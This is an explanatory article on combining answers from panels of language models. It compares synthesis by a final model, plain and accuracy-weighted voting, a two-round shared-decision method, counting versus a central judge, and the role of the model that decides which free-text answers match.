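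The final model adopted GPT-4o's entire solution. Its explanation was that the constant function "achieves exactly the theoretical lower bound" and was mathematically optimal. Ann and colleagues describe this reasoning as wrong, although the chosen proposal did have the better score. The choice more likely came from the scores in the final model's prompt than from the proof it wrote. A final model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why one panel answer was chosen.

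Ann and colleagues also compared synthesis with a program that returned the highest-scoring proposal. In 120 runs on three tasks, synthesis changed quality by −0.010 on a 0-to-1 scale, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to +0.094. The effect stayed near zero whether Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini did the synthesis. When reliable scores are available, the choice of final model may hardly matter, and software can select an answer without a final model. No such program exists for an essay on carbon taxes, so the final model has to judge the answers itself.

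### What voting loses

Voting avoids the influence of the final model's preferences but can discard right answers that only a few panel members gave. In the mathematics tests by Lee and colleagues, where each of three models answered three times, at least one answer was right in 83.6% of cases, but a right answer won the vote in only 72.2%.

A plain vote also ignores differences in ability. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give each model a weight of

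w = ln[(K − 1) × x ÷ (1 − x)]

where x is the model's accuracy and K is the number of possible answers. They prove that no other rule with the same information is more accurate on average, provided that the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. If all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

In the example, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong model outweighs the other two together, so the system always returns that model's answer and is right 90% of the time. A vote can therefore give one model complete control even without a final model, though this control comes from the model's measured accuracy rather than its place in the pipeline.

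Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues also propose estimating the weights without them, from how often the models agree. Independence is harder to satisfy because language models often make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cases where it doesn't hold.

### Sharing the decision among several models

Lee and colleagues try to recover correct answers that voting misses, without giving one model the final decision. If all the panel models have the same most frequent answer, their method returns it. Otherwise, each panel model chooses among up to four distinct answers, each with one solution rewritten in plain prose. If they all choose the same answer, the process ends.

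If the members disagree, each chooses again under pressure to change its mind. Its own choice appears once, and the rival answer with the most support on the original panel appears twice. If the rival answer has only one solution, the method reverses the order of the solutions instead. Members tend to abandon wrong choices more often than right ones under this pressure, so a choice that survives is more likely to be right.

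The method returns an answer if more than half of the members choose it in the second round and at least one of those members also chose it in the first. Suppose three members first choose A, B and C. If the member that chose A keeps it and the one that chose B switches to it, the method returns A. If no answer meets both conditions, the method returns the majority choice from the first round or, if there was none, the answer with the most votes over both rounds.

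The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The single-model column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated answers from the strongest panel member, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results.

| Panel | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) | Shared decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 74.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 |
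| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 70.1 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | 72.1 | 74.0 | 78.3 |

The shared decision beat majority voting by 3.2 to 6.2 points and used fewer tokens. The second round helped modestly. On problems where the members' first choices differed, those choices alone were 37.6% accurate. Repeating the question without added pressure raised accuracy to 39.2%, and showing the rival twice raised it to 41.6%.

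A single model, Qwen3-8B, still rewrote every solution, but accuracy was similar with other rewriters. Lee and colleagues also added their method to MoA, where it can override the final model's answer when that model and the last panel disagree. This addition raised accuracy. All these results come from testing models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, so they don't show whether the method would work for open-ended questions.

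### Counting answers instead of asking a judge

Direct counting can beat a central judge, particularly when the judge is weak. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) compared the two on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. Counting got 66.00% of the questions right and the judge got 60.67%, a difference of 16 questions.

The central judge was Qwen3-4B, a small model that read its own answer and those of three other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. It scored 59.00% on its own, and the panel's answers added only 1.67 points.

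The two methods also differed in how often they used the other three models. In the counting method, Qwen3-4B produced one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end. If the two matched, that was the result. If not, the other three models answered the question independently, and the software counted their votes. The vote took place on about a third of the MuSiQue questions, whereas the judge read all four models' answers every time.

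Shen and Yao also tested a version in which the four models read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. It scored 61.33%, close to the judge, so a final vote alone doesn't explain the 66.00%. They don't report a plain vote over four independent answers for comparison. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the gap between counting and the judge was also larger on MuSiQue than on the other six benchmarks. On average, counting scored 73.82% and the judge 71.45%.

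Several judges can also share a bias that voting doesn't remove. In another test, Shen and Yao asked the three outside models to choose between Qwen3-8B's earlier and later lines of reasoning, and took the majority choice. The later one won more than 90% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, the majority picked it just 5.6% of the time. When the judges read summaries of about equal length instead, they chose the later answer on MuSR 69.8% of the time, so length or detail had probably influenced them.

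### Who decides that two answers match?

A vote on free-text answers requires someone or something to decide which answers count as the same. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a web tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything and tallies the answers like an Olympic medal table. If one model names "Rock of Cashel" as the best castle in Ireland and another names "Cashel Rock", both votes should count for the same castle. The tool uses Google's Gemini Flash to merge such answers, and a related model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is one of the 12 voters.

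Merging two names for one castle is uncontroversial, but policies are harder to match. Suppose 12 models each name the best climate policy. Five choose emissions trading, four a carbon tax, and three a carbon tax that returns the money to households. The matching model determines the result, although it doesn't write an answer or vote. If it treats the last two answers as one policy, a carbon tax wins by seven votes to five. If it keeps them separate, emissions trading wins.

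Multiple-choice options avoid this problem because software can count the letters. But they give more influence to whoever writes the options, who decides whether the two kinds of carbon tax appear as one choice or two. If free text is necessary, a designer can save the panel's answers, have several models match them separately, and check how often the winner changes.
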